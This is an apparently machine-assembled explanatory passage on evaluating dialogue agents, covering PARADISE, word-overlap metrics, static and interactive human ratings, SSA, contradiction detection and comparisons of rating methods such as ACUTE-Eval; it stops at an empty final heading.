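# Evaluating dialogue agents: automatic metrics, human ratings and real interaction

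## What does evaluating a dialogue agent involve?

A dialogue agent is a program that holds a conversation with a person, by text or voice. Examples include telephone services that give train times, companions for casual chat, and general assistants that run on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it). Evaluating a dialogue agent means finding out how well it converses, usually by scoring its replies or whole conversations. Developers use these scores to decide whether a change made their agent better or worse, and researchers use them to compare agents from different laboratories. How hard an agent is to evaluate depends greatly on the kind of conversation.

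### Conversations with a goal and without one

In task dialogue the user wants something definite, such as a train time or a restaurant table, so an evaluator can check whether they got it. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) is the classic scheme for evaluating such conversations, and its example is a telephone service for train times. Before the test, the evaluator writes a key with the details each call should convey, for example that the caller wants to travel from Turin to Milan in the evening and that there is a train at eight. Task success is the share of details conveyed over many calls that match the key, corrected for chance matches. The evaluator also measures what *PARADISE* calls costs, such as the number of utterances and how many of them were used to clear up misunderstandings. Callers report their satisfaction in a questionnaire. A linear regression then finds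 the weights for task success and each cost that best predict satisfaction, which show how much each contributes.

Walker and colleagues compared two agents using invented data for sixteen callers. Agent A asks the caller to confirm every detail, while Agent B includes the confirmation in its next question. A gets the details right more often (0.83 against 0.66 on the success measure), but its callers spend 27 utterances on average repairing misunderstandings, compared with about 10 for B's callers. In these data, repairs lower satisfaction about twice as much as success raises it, so B performs better overall, although with so few callers the difference is only a trend.

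Once the evaluator has the weights, she can predict satisfaction from the record of the call, which costs less than giving users the questionnaire. Walker and colleagues warned against using the weights for other agents without further tests, and later work gave this warning some support. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that researchers fitted the formula on one real agent and applied it to another, and it worked much better for an agent that gave train schedules than for one that handled voice dialling. Even so, most evaluation studies of task dialogue still followed PARADISE in 2020, according to *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020).

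Open-domain dialogue, which is conversation on any topic with no fixed task, has no such key. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a speaker who suggests going to the cinema. In the recorded conversation, the other speaker declines and asks for something more active. An agent that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing has also replied sensibly, but BLEU, a metric that counts words and phrases shared with the recorded reply, gives it a score of zero. Almost any context allows many good replies, and Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, call it impractical to collect a set of correct ones for comparison. (The NSF is the US National Science Foundation.) Evaluators judge replies by their qualities instead: whether a reply sounds like something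 a person would write, fits what came before, contradicts what the agent said earlier, and is specific to the conversation.

Conversations with a task and conversations without one are less distinct than they were, since people now ask the same assistant to plan a trip and to commiserate about the weather. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, 2025) accordingly lists task completion among the things to evaluate, alongside response quality, user experience and memory. Conversation without a task is still harder to score.

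### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) sorts evaluation methods for open-domain dialogue into automatic, static and interactive. An invented conversation shows how they differ. Marta tells a friend that her sister moved to Lisbon last week and that the flat feels empty. The friend answers, "You must miss her. Do you talk often?" Researchers with a record of this exchange give Marta's message to the agent under test, which replies, "That sounds lonely. When will you see her next?"

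In automatic evaluation, a program scores the reply. The oldest programs treat the friend's answer as a reference reply and count the words that the agent's reply shares with it. Here only "you" and "her" match, two words out of nine, so the score is low. A senseless reply such as "You must miss Lisbon" would score higher, with three words out of four. Other automatic metrics ignore the reference reply. Some measure how close the reply is in meaning to the context, and others measure how varied an agent's replies are across a whole test. In recent years researchers have often prompted a large language model to give the rating. All of these methods are cheaper than human labour, and a program can score thousands of replies overnight and do it again after every change to the agent.

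In static evaluation, the agent writes only the last turn of a conversation, and people write everything before it. A rater who took no part in the conversation reads Marta's message and the agent's reply and judges, say, whether the reply makes sense. It does, so the agent passes. This takes the rater perhaps half a minute. Finch and Choi point out that static evaluation doesn't reveal whether an agent repeats itself or forgets what the user told it. It also doesn't show how well the agent recovers from a misunderstanding.

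In interactive evaluation, Marta is a participant rater, who judges a conversation she took part in. She talks to the agent live, receives the same sympathetic first reply, and answers that she will fly out in May. Six turns later the agent asks whether she has any brothers or sisters, and she gives the conversation two points out of five. Finch and Choi expect her rating to be more trustworthy than an outside rater's, because casual talk has no clear aim beyond satisfying the person in it, and an outside rater can only guess at her satisfaction from his own tastes. However, each rating takes a whole conversation of somebody's time. Comparisons between agents are also less controlled, since Marta would have answered a different agent differently, and no two agents face quite the same material.

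Evaluators can choose separately who talks to the agent and who gives the score, but these names combine the two choices. An outside rater can score the transcript of Marta's live conversation, as can an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to rate what it reads. A user simulator, a model that plays the user's part, can also take Marta's place.

Finch and Choi also counted how often researchers used each kind of evaluation. Among 20 papers on open-domain dialogue from 2018 to 2020, 17 used automatic metrics and 16 used static evaluation, and most used both. Only 2 had people talk to the agent and then rate it, and no paper used all three. The sample is small and hand-picked, mainly from leading conferences. The tally also leaves three papers without any human rating, while Finch and Choi's text mentions two. Still, researchers rarely used the method that comes closest to real use.

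Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) made a much larger but coarser count in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* They had language models read 14,171 conference papers and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with generating text, about a quarter of them on dialogue. Some 95% of these papers used automatic metrics. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge compared its ratings with human ones. Yang and colleagues did not separate static from interactive evaluation, so their count does not show whether live conversation has become more common in research since Finch and Choi's study.

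### Replies, conversations and whole agents

Whether an automatic metric can replace more expensive human ratings depends on how closely the two agree, and researchers check this at three levels. At the reply level, they compare the metric's score for each reply with the human rating. At the conversation level, they do the same for whole conversations. At the system level, they average each agent's metric scores and human ratings separately, then compare the averages.

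The usual measure of agreement is correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation is close to 1 when the two scores rise together along a straight line, close to 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one falls as the other rises. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on how the two scores order the items. A metric can do very well at one level and badly at another, as an invented example shows. Three agents have each written two replies, and every reply has a human rating and a metric score.

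| Agent | Human ratings (1–5) | Human average | Metric scores (0–100) | Metric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2 | 50, 30 | 40 |
| B | 2, 4 | 3 | 60, 40 | 50 |
| C | 3, 5 | 4 | 70, 50 | 60 |

At the system level, the metric's averages of 40, 50 and 60 rise in step with the human averages of 2, 3 and 4, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations both equal 1. If C's metric average were 95, the order would still match and Spearman would stay at 1, but Pearson would drop to 0.94. At the reply level, the same metric is misleading. It gives the better reply the lower score for every agent, and the Pearson correlation across all six replies is −0.2.

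Real metrics show a milder form of this. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, tested 23 metrics on 10 collections of human ratings. In one collection, METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms, had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 with the ratings of single replies and 0.94 with the agents' average ratings. In another, FlowScore, which models how the content of a conversation develops from turn to turn, had a correlation of 0.15 for whole conversations and 0.91 for agents. Averaging probably explains much of the rise, because a metric's errors on individual items tend to cancel out.

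A high system-level correlation can also mean very little. If a test includes only two agents, a metric either ranks them correctly or reverses them, so the correlation must be exactly 1 or −1. Two of the datasets that Yeh and colleagues used had only two agents, and METEOR's correlation was −1 on one and 1 on the other.

*What is wrong with you?* (2022) averaged the human ratings of the replies in each conversation and compared the result with a different person's rating of the whole conversation. The Pearson correlation was 0.45. Some of that gap must come from the change of raters, but it seems unwise to assume that good replies add up to a good conversation. Which level of evaluation matters depends on the purpose. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent can use a metric that misjudges many single replies, as long as its averages rank the versions correctly, but a program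 that blocks bad replies before the user sees them needs to be right about each one.

### Consistent scores and meaningful scores

Agreement with human ratings is good evidence for a metric only if the ratings are reliable and valid. A reliable measurement gives the same result when repeated, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that work with people, points out that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting the words in a reply gives the same result every time, but the count is little evidence of whether Marta felt understood.

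Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link the distinction to two types of error: random error, which varies between repetitions and reduces reliability, and systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction every time and reduces validity. A rater who is generous on Monday and harsh on Tuesday commits random error, which a second rater will often expose. A rater who always prefers longer replies commits systematic error, and if the other raters share the preference, repeating the ratings won't reveal it. Human ratings of dialogue are prone to both. Mehri and colleagues note that the same person may score differently when their mood changes. This is one reason researchers collect several ratings of the same material and compute agreement statistics such as kappa, which accounts for agreement by chance. Word-overlap metrics are perfectly repeatable,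 but their validity is in doubt.

Researchers have mostly defended the validity of a new metric by showing that it correlates with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues call this convergent validity, meaning agreement with another accepted measure of the same thing, and they object that the human ratings may not be valid either. A stricter test is criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as correlation with an external criterion. For a tutoring agent, Mehri and colleagues suggest the learning gain, the difference between a student's test results before and after using the agent. For an agent that makes recommendations, the criterion could be how often users follow them. Casual conversation has no equally obvious outcome, which makes the test hard to apply there.

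Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* that researchers have almost always checked word-overlap metrics, trained metrics and LLM judges against what people thought of a dialogue agent's replies, and hardly ever against what users did afterwards. They name PARADISE as the closest precedent for testing against users' behaviour, but PARADISE predicted satisfaction, which is also an opinion.

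The methods therefore differ in how much effort they take and how closely they reflect real use. A word-overlap score takes almost no effort to compute, a static rating takes a moment of someone's attention, an interactive rating requires a conversation, and evidence about outcomes requires a working agent with actual users. Researchers use the easier methods in the hope that their scores predict the results of the harder ones. This raises the questions of which easier scores predict which harder ones, and whether either predicts what happens when people use the agent.

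## What do naturalness, coherence, consistency and specificity mean?

An invented exchange shows what raters look for in each quality. Marta tells an agent about her sister in Lisbon, and the agent says it has never been to Portugal. She then writes, "I'm flying out in May. What should I see?" The reply "Take the old tram up to Alfama. I've only seen pictures, but your sister may know a good café there" does well on all four qualities. Each reply in the table fails on one of them.

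| Quality | What the rater judges | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Does it read like something a fluent speaker would write? | "For seeing, tram of Alfama is good to you." |
| Coherence | Does it make sense after what came before? | "Yes, I prefer my eggs boiled." |
| Consistency | Does it agree with what the agent said earlier, with what the user said and with the agent's persona? | "Take the tram up to Alfama. I rode it every day when I lived there." |
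| Specificity | Does it belong to this conversation rather than to dozens of others? | "There's always so much to see! Have a great trip." |

Raters usually see plainer wording than these definitions. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), raters judged naturalness by answering "How naturally did this user speak English?" and coherence by saying how often the user said something that did not make sense. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), raters marked each reply for two kinds of inconsistency: contradicting the agent's own earlier words, and contradicting or misremembering the user's.

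"Natural" can also mean human-like. See and colleagues measured this with a separate question, which asked raters whether they thought the other speaker was a bot or a human.

### Many names for the same quality

Researchers do not use these names consistently. In the papers they surveyed, Finch and Choi found 21 differently named dimensions of human evaluation, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Many had much the same definition. Relevance, appropriateness, logic and sensibleness, for example, all described whether a reply fits what precedes it. Sometimes one name had two meanings. One paper defined consistency as whether a reply was fluent and grammatical, and coherence could describe either a single reply or a whole conversation.

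Finch and Choi merged the names into eight dimensions: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity (moving the conversation on to new topics) and overall quality. They left out two dimensions that apply only to agents built to convey factual knowledge. Some of the mergers are debatable. For example, they put specificity under informativeness, but "Your sister must be counting the days" is specific to Marta's conversation and gives her no new information.

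Even papers that used the same name for a quality rated it on different scales. Nine papers rated fluency on scales of 0–2, 0–3, 1–5 or 1–10, so a score of 2 is perfect in one paper and close to the bottom in another.

The same confusion exists in research on all kinds of generated text. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, studied 165 papers from 2000 to 2019. They found 204 named dimensions, which they reduced to 71 distinct criteria, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022). They called for standard definitions and for sheets recording how each evaluation was run. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template for such a sheet, with mostly multiple-choice questions. Filling it in makes differences between studies visible but doesn't remove them. When Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria in their 2020–2025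 papers, they had to add six categories to the 111 in the scheme they started from.

### Two questions and one score

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google presented Meena, an agent trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They scored it with the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), which asks raters very few questions. Other questions they tried in pilot studies added no information or led to less agreement among raters.

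The rater reads a reply in its context and decides whether it makes sense. If anything seems off, because the reply is confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong, the answer is no. Only if the answer is yes does the rater go on to decide whether the reply is specific to the context. Adiwardana and colleagues give the example of someone who says that they love tennis. "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost anywhere, whereas an enthusiastic remark about Roger Federer is specific. A reply that doesn't make sense counts as not specific. SSA is then the mean of two percentages, the share of replies that are sensible and the share that are specific:

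SSA = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

A nonsensical reply gets no points, a sensible but bland reply gets half a point, and a reply that is both sensible and specific gets a full point.

To show why sensibleness alone is not enough, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, a trivial agent that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They compared it with DialoGPT, a neural conversation model from Microsoft, on 1,477 prepared contexts of one to three turns.

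| Agent | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

GenericBot wins on sensibleness because "I don't know" is a reasonable answer to many questions, though not all. Raters accepted it from someone asked to name a favourite island, but not from someone who had just chosen Fiji and was asked what was nice about it. DialoGPT leads by 16 points once specificity is also counted.

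The average can also hide differences. In live conversations, the older agents Mitsuku and Cleverbot both had an SSA of 56%, but Mitsuku was more often sensible (72% against 68%) and Cleverbot more often specific (45% against 40%). XiaoIce, a Chinese companion agent, got only 31% (45% sensible, 17% specific), below GenericBot's 35%, although the volunteers who talked to it reported empathy and personality. The comparison is loose, because GenericBot's score comes from prepared contexts and XiaoIce's from live chats in Mandarin, in which volunteers shared accounts and probably used a limited version of the agent. Still, it is hard to believe that people would rather talk to GenericBot. SSA does not measure warmth, and Adiwardana and colleagues list empathy among the things it leaves out.

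In live conversations with each other, people gave sensible responses 97% of the time and specific responses 75% of the time, for a sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) of 86%. The full version of Meena had an SSA of 79%.

Adiwardana and colleagues call SSA a proxy for human likeness, and they tested that directly. They repeated the static evaluation with a different question: did the reply look like one that a human might give in that context? Across agents, SSA and the share of "human-like" labels had an R² of 0.96. (R² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line through the other accounts for, and here it is the square of the Pearson correlation.)

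This is weaker support than it looks, because it is a system-level result and there were few agents to compare. Mitsuku and XiaoIce took part only in live conversations, so the only agents it could include are Cleverbot, DialoGPT, GenericBot and versions of Meena. The point at the top right represents human replies, and a point at the far end of a line tends to raise R².

Sensibleness alone also had a higher R² (0.99) than SSA, while specificity alone had 0.89. By this test, the specificity question adds nothing, probably because people do say "I don't know" and "ok", so a dull reply can look human. The better argument for the specificity question is that developers don't want dull agents.

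### Catching contradictions

SSA has no separate rating for consistency. Raters mark a contradictory reply as not sensible, for example when a speaker who has just said they like science fiction films says they dislike films. They can catch a contradiction only if they can see the earlier remark, and the prepared contexts used to evaluate Meena had at most three turns, none written by the agent.

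Contradictions are also rare enough to miss in short samples. Finch and colleagues had students hold 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four agents, and contradictions and needless repetitions appeared in about 5% of the agents' replies. If these errors occur independently, a rater has about a 5% chance of seeing one in a single reply and a better than even chance of seeing one in all fifteen of an agent's replies in a conversation.

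Reading whole conversations is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for contradictions. Most use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of sentence pairs with these labels. The pairs come from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker plays a character described by a few short facts. As *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024) explains, the labels are based on triples such as (i, have_pet, dog), so "I have a dog" would contradict "I've never owned a pet".

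Researchers can test an agent with the same material. According to *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020), the evaluation set has 542 cases, each with 31 candidate replies: ten that follow from the persona, ten that contradict it, ten that are neutral, and the person's actual reply. The agent ranks the replies, and a consistent agent should put the contradictions near the bottom.

But many contradictions have nothing to do with a persona, so Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built a broader dataset, DECODE, in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. Crowdworkers continued existing conversations so that the last message contradicted an earlier one by the same speaker, which gave 17,713 examples. Three other people checked 4,121 of them, and the researchers added an equal number of conversations without a contradiction.

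Their best detector pairs the newest message with each earlier message by the same speaker, estimates the probability that each pair contains a contradiction, and keeps the highest. In one of their conversations, an agent says it is a stay-at-home mother. Asked how many children it has, it replies that it has none yet but a wedding is planned. The second answer is sensible by itself, and the contradiction appears only when it is paired with the earlier message.

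This detector was right on 93% of the written conversations and 85% of a balanced set of conversations between people and agents. A model that read the whole conversation at once was right on 97% of the written conversations but only 70% of the others. To find out why, Nie and colleagues removed the contradictions by deleting the contradicted messages. The whole-conversation model still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of cases. It had apparently learned to recognize the style of people paid to write contradictions. Because the pairing method compares a speaker's messages only with each other, it cannot detect that an agent has forgotten what the user said.

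Contradictions are even harder to detect in real conversations, because most replies contradict nothing. When Nie and colleagues ran the detector on 764 complete conversations, it found 74% of the 381 real contradictions (roughly 280), but it also raised about 900 false alarms, so only 24% of its alarms were correct. It did much better as a measure of whole agents. Its average score for each agent had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found.

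That correlation may not hold if developers use the detector to improve an agent. Nie and colleagues had one agent generate 40 candidate replies and used the detector to avoid contradictory ones. Contradictions fell from 29% to 1% according to the detector, but only from 32% to 26% according to human judges. Researchers still use both datasets, and *MoCoRP* (2025) describes them as resources for making agents keep to a persona.

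### Engaging is not the same as human-like

Adiwardana and colleagues aimed for human likeness, but people may enjoy talking to something that plainly isn't human. See and colleagues had looked into this a year earlier using a small neural network trained on PersonaChat. They varied how much it repeated itself, how specific its replies were, how closely they related to the user's last message, and how often it asked questions. They did this either by raising or lowering the probability of certain words while the agent was writing, or by training it with an extra number that stood for, say, the proportion of questions.

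This produced 28 versions. More than 100 crowdworkers tested each one, chatting for six turns and then answering eight questions, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4. See and colleagues adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters.

| Speaker | Engagingness | Humanness | Fluency | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.04 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.68 |
| Agent without controls | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 3.35 |
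| Agent with less repetition | 2.82 | 2.40 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| Agent with less repetition and more questions | 2.99 | 2.35 | 3.54 | 3.47 |

Reducing repetition helped most and improved every rating. The most engaging version also asked a question in about 66% of its replies, compared with 29% in the human conversations. People enjoyed talking to it almost as much as to another person, and it scored higher than people on fluency but a full point lower on humanness. Fluency, humanness and enjoyment are therefore separate qualities, which is a reason to doubt Finch and Choi's decision to classify humanness under overall quality.

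The near-tie on engagingness should be read with some caution, because the human score wasn't hard to match. Paid strangers were getting to know each other in assigned roles, and a score of 3 means that they enjoyed the conversation "somewhat". See and colleagues also suspect that people would be less tolerant of constant questions in ordinary life.

"Specificity" is another name with two meanings. They measured it by the rarity of words. If a dataset has R replies and c of them contain a word, the word's rarity is log(R/c), which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over the reply. Before rescaling, a word found in one reply in 10,000 therefore scores four times as high as a word found in one in ten. Raters found the agent more engaging (2.96 against 2.82) and a better listener when it had a moderate preference for rare words. An extreme preference made it answer a law student with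 a jumble of fragments in several languages. That reply was highly specific by word rarity, but under SSA it would count as neither sensible nor specific.

The wording of questions mattered too. Raters scored the moderately specific version only slightly higher for interestingness than the version with ordinary words (2.94 against 2.84). But when See and colleagues showed other raters two conversations side by side and asked which speaker was more interesting, 75.5% chose the more specific agent. The original question had asked how interesting or boring the conversation was, and See and colleagues suspect that people were rating the task.

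Ratings of one quality can also depend on another. After reading 100 examples, See and colleagues picked a setting that made the agent less likely to ignore the user. Crowdworkers rated the agent a slightly worse listener, perhaps because its replies made less sense (3.41 against 3.70).

### Which qualities still separate agents?

Fluency was already a weak test of the dialogue agents that Finch and colleagues selected in 2021 for their study. Raters found that fewer than 1% of replies were hard to understand, but that 15–20% went against common sense, about 10% ignored what the user had just said, and 5–15% showed a lack of empathy or misread the user's feelings.

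Although grammatical errors were rare, raters' scores for the grammaticality of every reply, on a five-point scale, differed significantly between five of the six pairs of agents. The rates of self-contradiction that raters marked also differed significantly for five pairs, but the rates of contradicting the user differed for only one. Finch and colleagues note that their four agents may have contradicted the user at similar rates by coincidence.

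Yang and colleagues found that human evaluations of dialogue relied far less on fluency and informativeness by 2025 than in 2020, which they attribute to better language models. Coherence was the most common criterion overall, while engagingness and appropriateness were most characteristic of dialogue research. These counts reflect what researchers chose to measure, and researchers can drop a criterion because they assume that agents no longer differ on it. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether raters can tell the newest agents apart on each quality.

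The shift to LLM judges is also changing which qualities researchers evaluate. Yang and colleagues found that researchers using LLM judges and those using human raters were both interested in appropriateness, but those using LLM judges gave more weight to helpfulness and the absence of toxic language. Neither quality is among the 21 names that Finch and Choi collected.

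## How are human ratings collected, and which method best tells agents apart?

A researcher who wants to know which of two agents is more engaging can collect ratings in several ways. She can ask raters for a score from 1 to 5 after every reply, or for one score after the whole conversation. She can have them choose between two candidate replies, one from each agent, as they chat. She can show them two finished conversations and ask which agent they would rather talk to. Or she can have them mark particular behaviours by the agents, such as ignoring what the user just said, instead of judging engagement. The methods differ in cost and in sensitivity, which is how readily a method detects a real difference between two agents.

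### Scores from 1 to 5

When raters score every reply, a developer can see where a conversation went wrong. If a user mentions her sister in Lisbon and the agent later asks whether she has any brothers or sisters, that reply gets a low score and the replies around it don't. But scoring every reply is slow. Finch and colleagues had outside raters score conversations of about 30 turns on eight qualities. Scoring every reply took a median of 19.9 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for scoring the conversation as a whole. Scores for single replies can also miss a fault that builds up over time. Six cheerful questions in a row might each get a good score, even though together they make the conversation feel like an interview.

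A rater who gives one score at the end can take such patterns into account, but the developer then can't tell which fault lowered the score. The score also depends on what else the rater has seen. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) point out in *ACUTE-EVAL* that the first agent a rater meets influences the scores for those that follow.

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, measured a related effect, anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. They asked 77 crowdworkers to rate replies for readability and coherence, using any number they liked. About half also saw the reply a person had given in the recorded conversation, labelled with a score of 100. When both questions appeared on one screen, these workers' ratings averaged 72.9, compared with 58.9 for workers who saw no example. They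 also rated more consistently in three of four comparisons, though some of that consistency may have come from the shared starting point. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the example reply, because workers saw both or neither.

The pool of raters changes too. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, ran the same task on three days on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Each day, a different group of workers who met the same entry requirements rated 200 short stories written by people, with three workers per story. The average score for relevance was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Agreement about coherence was already low on the first day and fell to chance on the second. Many workers were hardly reading. Removing everyone who typically spent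 less than 40 seconds on a story eliminated about 42% of the ratings.

Those raters judged stories, but Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that scores for dialogue agents also depended heavily on the day they were collected, so they had workers rate all four of their agents at the same time. Readers therefore can't conclude much from comparing a 3.9 in one paper with a 3.7 in another, and developers who want to know whether a new version is better have to collect fresh scores for the old one too.

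### Choosing between two agents

Raters find it easier to compare two things than to place one on a scale. Karpinska and colleagues recruited workers to rate stories written by people and by GPT-2, an early language model. The two kinds of story got similar average ratings when each worker saw only one kind, but the human stories scored significantly higher when each worker rated one of each for the same prompt. Researchers can also drop the scale and ask only which of the two is better.

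Li and colleagues built ACUTE-Eval on this idea. The researcher first collects conversations that people have held with agent A and agent B. A rater sees one conversation with each agent side by side, with the agents' turns in colour and the people's in grey, so that he judges only the agents. He answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and may add a short reason. The researcher counts the wins and applies a binomial test, which gives the probability that coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven. With 100 choices, the smallest significant split at the 5% level is 61 to 39.

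Li and colleagues also compared ways of wording the question. They showed about 20 raters the same pair of conversations, one between two people and one between a person and a weak agent, and measured how many raters chose the same speaker. About 70% agreed when asked which speaker was more boring, and 87% agreed when asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting. With about 20 raters, the difference is only three or four people, so the ranking of the wordings is tentative.

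Their checks on raters are easier to defend. Each rater's first comparison has a known answer, again with two people on one side and a weak agent on the other, and the researchers exclude anyone who gets it wrong. They also limit how many pairs one person can judge, because in early trials a few busy workers could sway the result. When they put the same agent on both sides, the choices split close to 50–50, which suggests raters had no strong preference for left or right.

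Li and colleagues present the method as more sensitive than 1–5 scores, but their evidence is mixed. With conversations about encyclopaedia topics, the choices separated 8 of 10 pairs of speakers and the scores separated 6. On PersonaChat, engagingness scores from earlier papers separated 5 of 9 pairs, while choices between conversations with people separated only 3. Choices separated all 9 when raters read conversations that each agent had held with itself, but this shortcut has its own problems. A practical advantage is that researchers can reuse stored conversations to compare a new agent with an old one without asking anybody to talk to the old one.

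Raters can also compare agents during a conversation. Marta writes a message, sees one reply from each agent in random order, and picks the better one. The conversation continues from that reply. Each conversation provides several comparisons, and Marta quickly notices a reply that makes no sense because she is waiting for an answer. But the conversation soon contains turns by both agents and leaves out the rejected replies. The developer therefore can't see how an agent carries on after a rejected reply, and faults that span the whole conversation, such as repetition, become hard to trace to one agent.

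When raters choose between two agents, their choices show which agent wins but not how good either is, and the number of pairs grows quickly as agents are added. Li and colleagues had seven agents and a human speaker, which made 28 pairs, whereas scoring them individually would have meant rating eight speakers.

### Five methods tested on the same agents

Smith and colleagues compared these methods directly. Crowdworkers played a character described in two sentences, opened with "Hi!", and exchanged six messages each with an agent. The researchers tested five methods:

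- a choice between two replies at every turn;
- a choice between two finished conversations with people, as in ACUTE-Eval;
- the same choice between conversations that each agent held with itself;
- a yes/no tick for each reply;
- a 1–5 score at the end of the conversation.

They asked about three qualities: which agent or reply the rater preferred, which sounded more human and which was more interesting.

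All the agents were versions of BlenderBot, an open-domain agent from Facebook. The full version has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was fine-tuned on conversations, and must write at least 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per reply. Smith and colleagues compared it with a version that had no minimum length, one with 90 million parameters, and one trained only on Reddit posts. They expected the full version to be better than each of the others. For the two methods based on single agents, they drew ratings of both agents at random and counted how often the full version's was higher. The table gives the full version's win rate on the preference question.

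| What differs | Choice between replies | Choice between conversations with people | Choice between an agent's conversations with itself | Yes/no per reply | 1–5 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Model size | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Raters noticed the difference in length when they saw the two agents side by side, but hardly at all when they judged one agent at a time. Having people choose between replies was the best way to identify the agent that had not been fine-tuned on conversations, whose answers often made little sense in context. Raters who only read finished conversations were much less likely to notice this problem. On the humanness question, they chose the fine-tuned agent 54% of the time, compared with 93% for people who chose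 replies as they talked. All the methods were weak at distinguishing models of different sizes, though the score given at the end of the conversation did best.

The 93% overstates the advantage because of how Smith and colleagues counted. Raters preferred the fine-tuned agent's reply in 80% of all choices, and in 82% once the researchers left out the first reply, which is usually a greeting. Awarding each conversation to the agent that had won more of its turns then produced the 93%. Majority voting exaggerates any preference. For example, if one agent wins each of five independent choices with a probability of 82%, it wins the majority about 96% of the time. Smith and colleagues chose these rules because they made the gaps between agents largest. The raw 80% is still well above the 70% for whole conversations. For reply length, the raw figure is 63%, so choices between replies are further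 behind the 77% for whole conversations than they are in the table.

A high win rate for the expected winner is also only an indirect test of sensitivity, because the true size of the difference is unknown. In the model-size comparison, an earlier ACUTE-Eval study had found no significant difference between the two agents, so a method that gave 49% may have been right. If raters like long replies for their length alone, the method that gives 82% may be the one most affected by that bias.

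Choices took more work than scores. For each pair of agents and each question, workers spent an average of 5.7 hours choosing between replies and 6.0 hours choosing between conversations. The ticks and final scores together took 4.4 hours per agent and covered all three questions. Comparing two agents on all three questions therefore took 17 or 18 hours with choices and about 9 hours with ticks and scores. These totals depend on how much data Smith and colleagues collected. The hours needed for a significant result roughly followed the win rates, so the best method again depended on the pair.

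The final scores were less stable, however. When Smith and colleagues divided the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes' work, the win rate from final scores had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 percentage points between blocks. The standard deviation was 8 to 11 points for choices between replies, counted one by one, and 6 to 9 points for choices between conversations that agents had with themselves. Each conversation gives only one final score, after several minutes of chat, so each block contains few of them.

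Because the same workers ticked each reply and then scored the conversation, Smith and colleagues could also fit a regression that predicted the final score from the ticks for the six replies. Later replies generally had more weight. This looks like the recency effect from psychology, in which people give more weight to what they have just seen, especially when they judge immediately. An agent that begins badly and ends well may therefore get a higher score than one that does the reverse, even if their replies are equally good on average.

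First impressions also distort the choices. On first replies, the large agent won only 26% of the preference choices against the small one, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. An evaluator who used very short conversations could have concluded that the small agent was far better.

Smith and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of choice, with one choice between replies for every five between conversations. On the preference question, this gave 80% for length, 54% for size and 69% for fine-tuning, close to the results from choices between whole conversations alone.

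### Labelling particular behaviours

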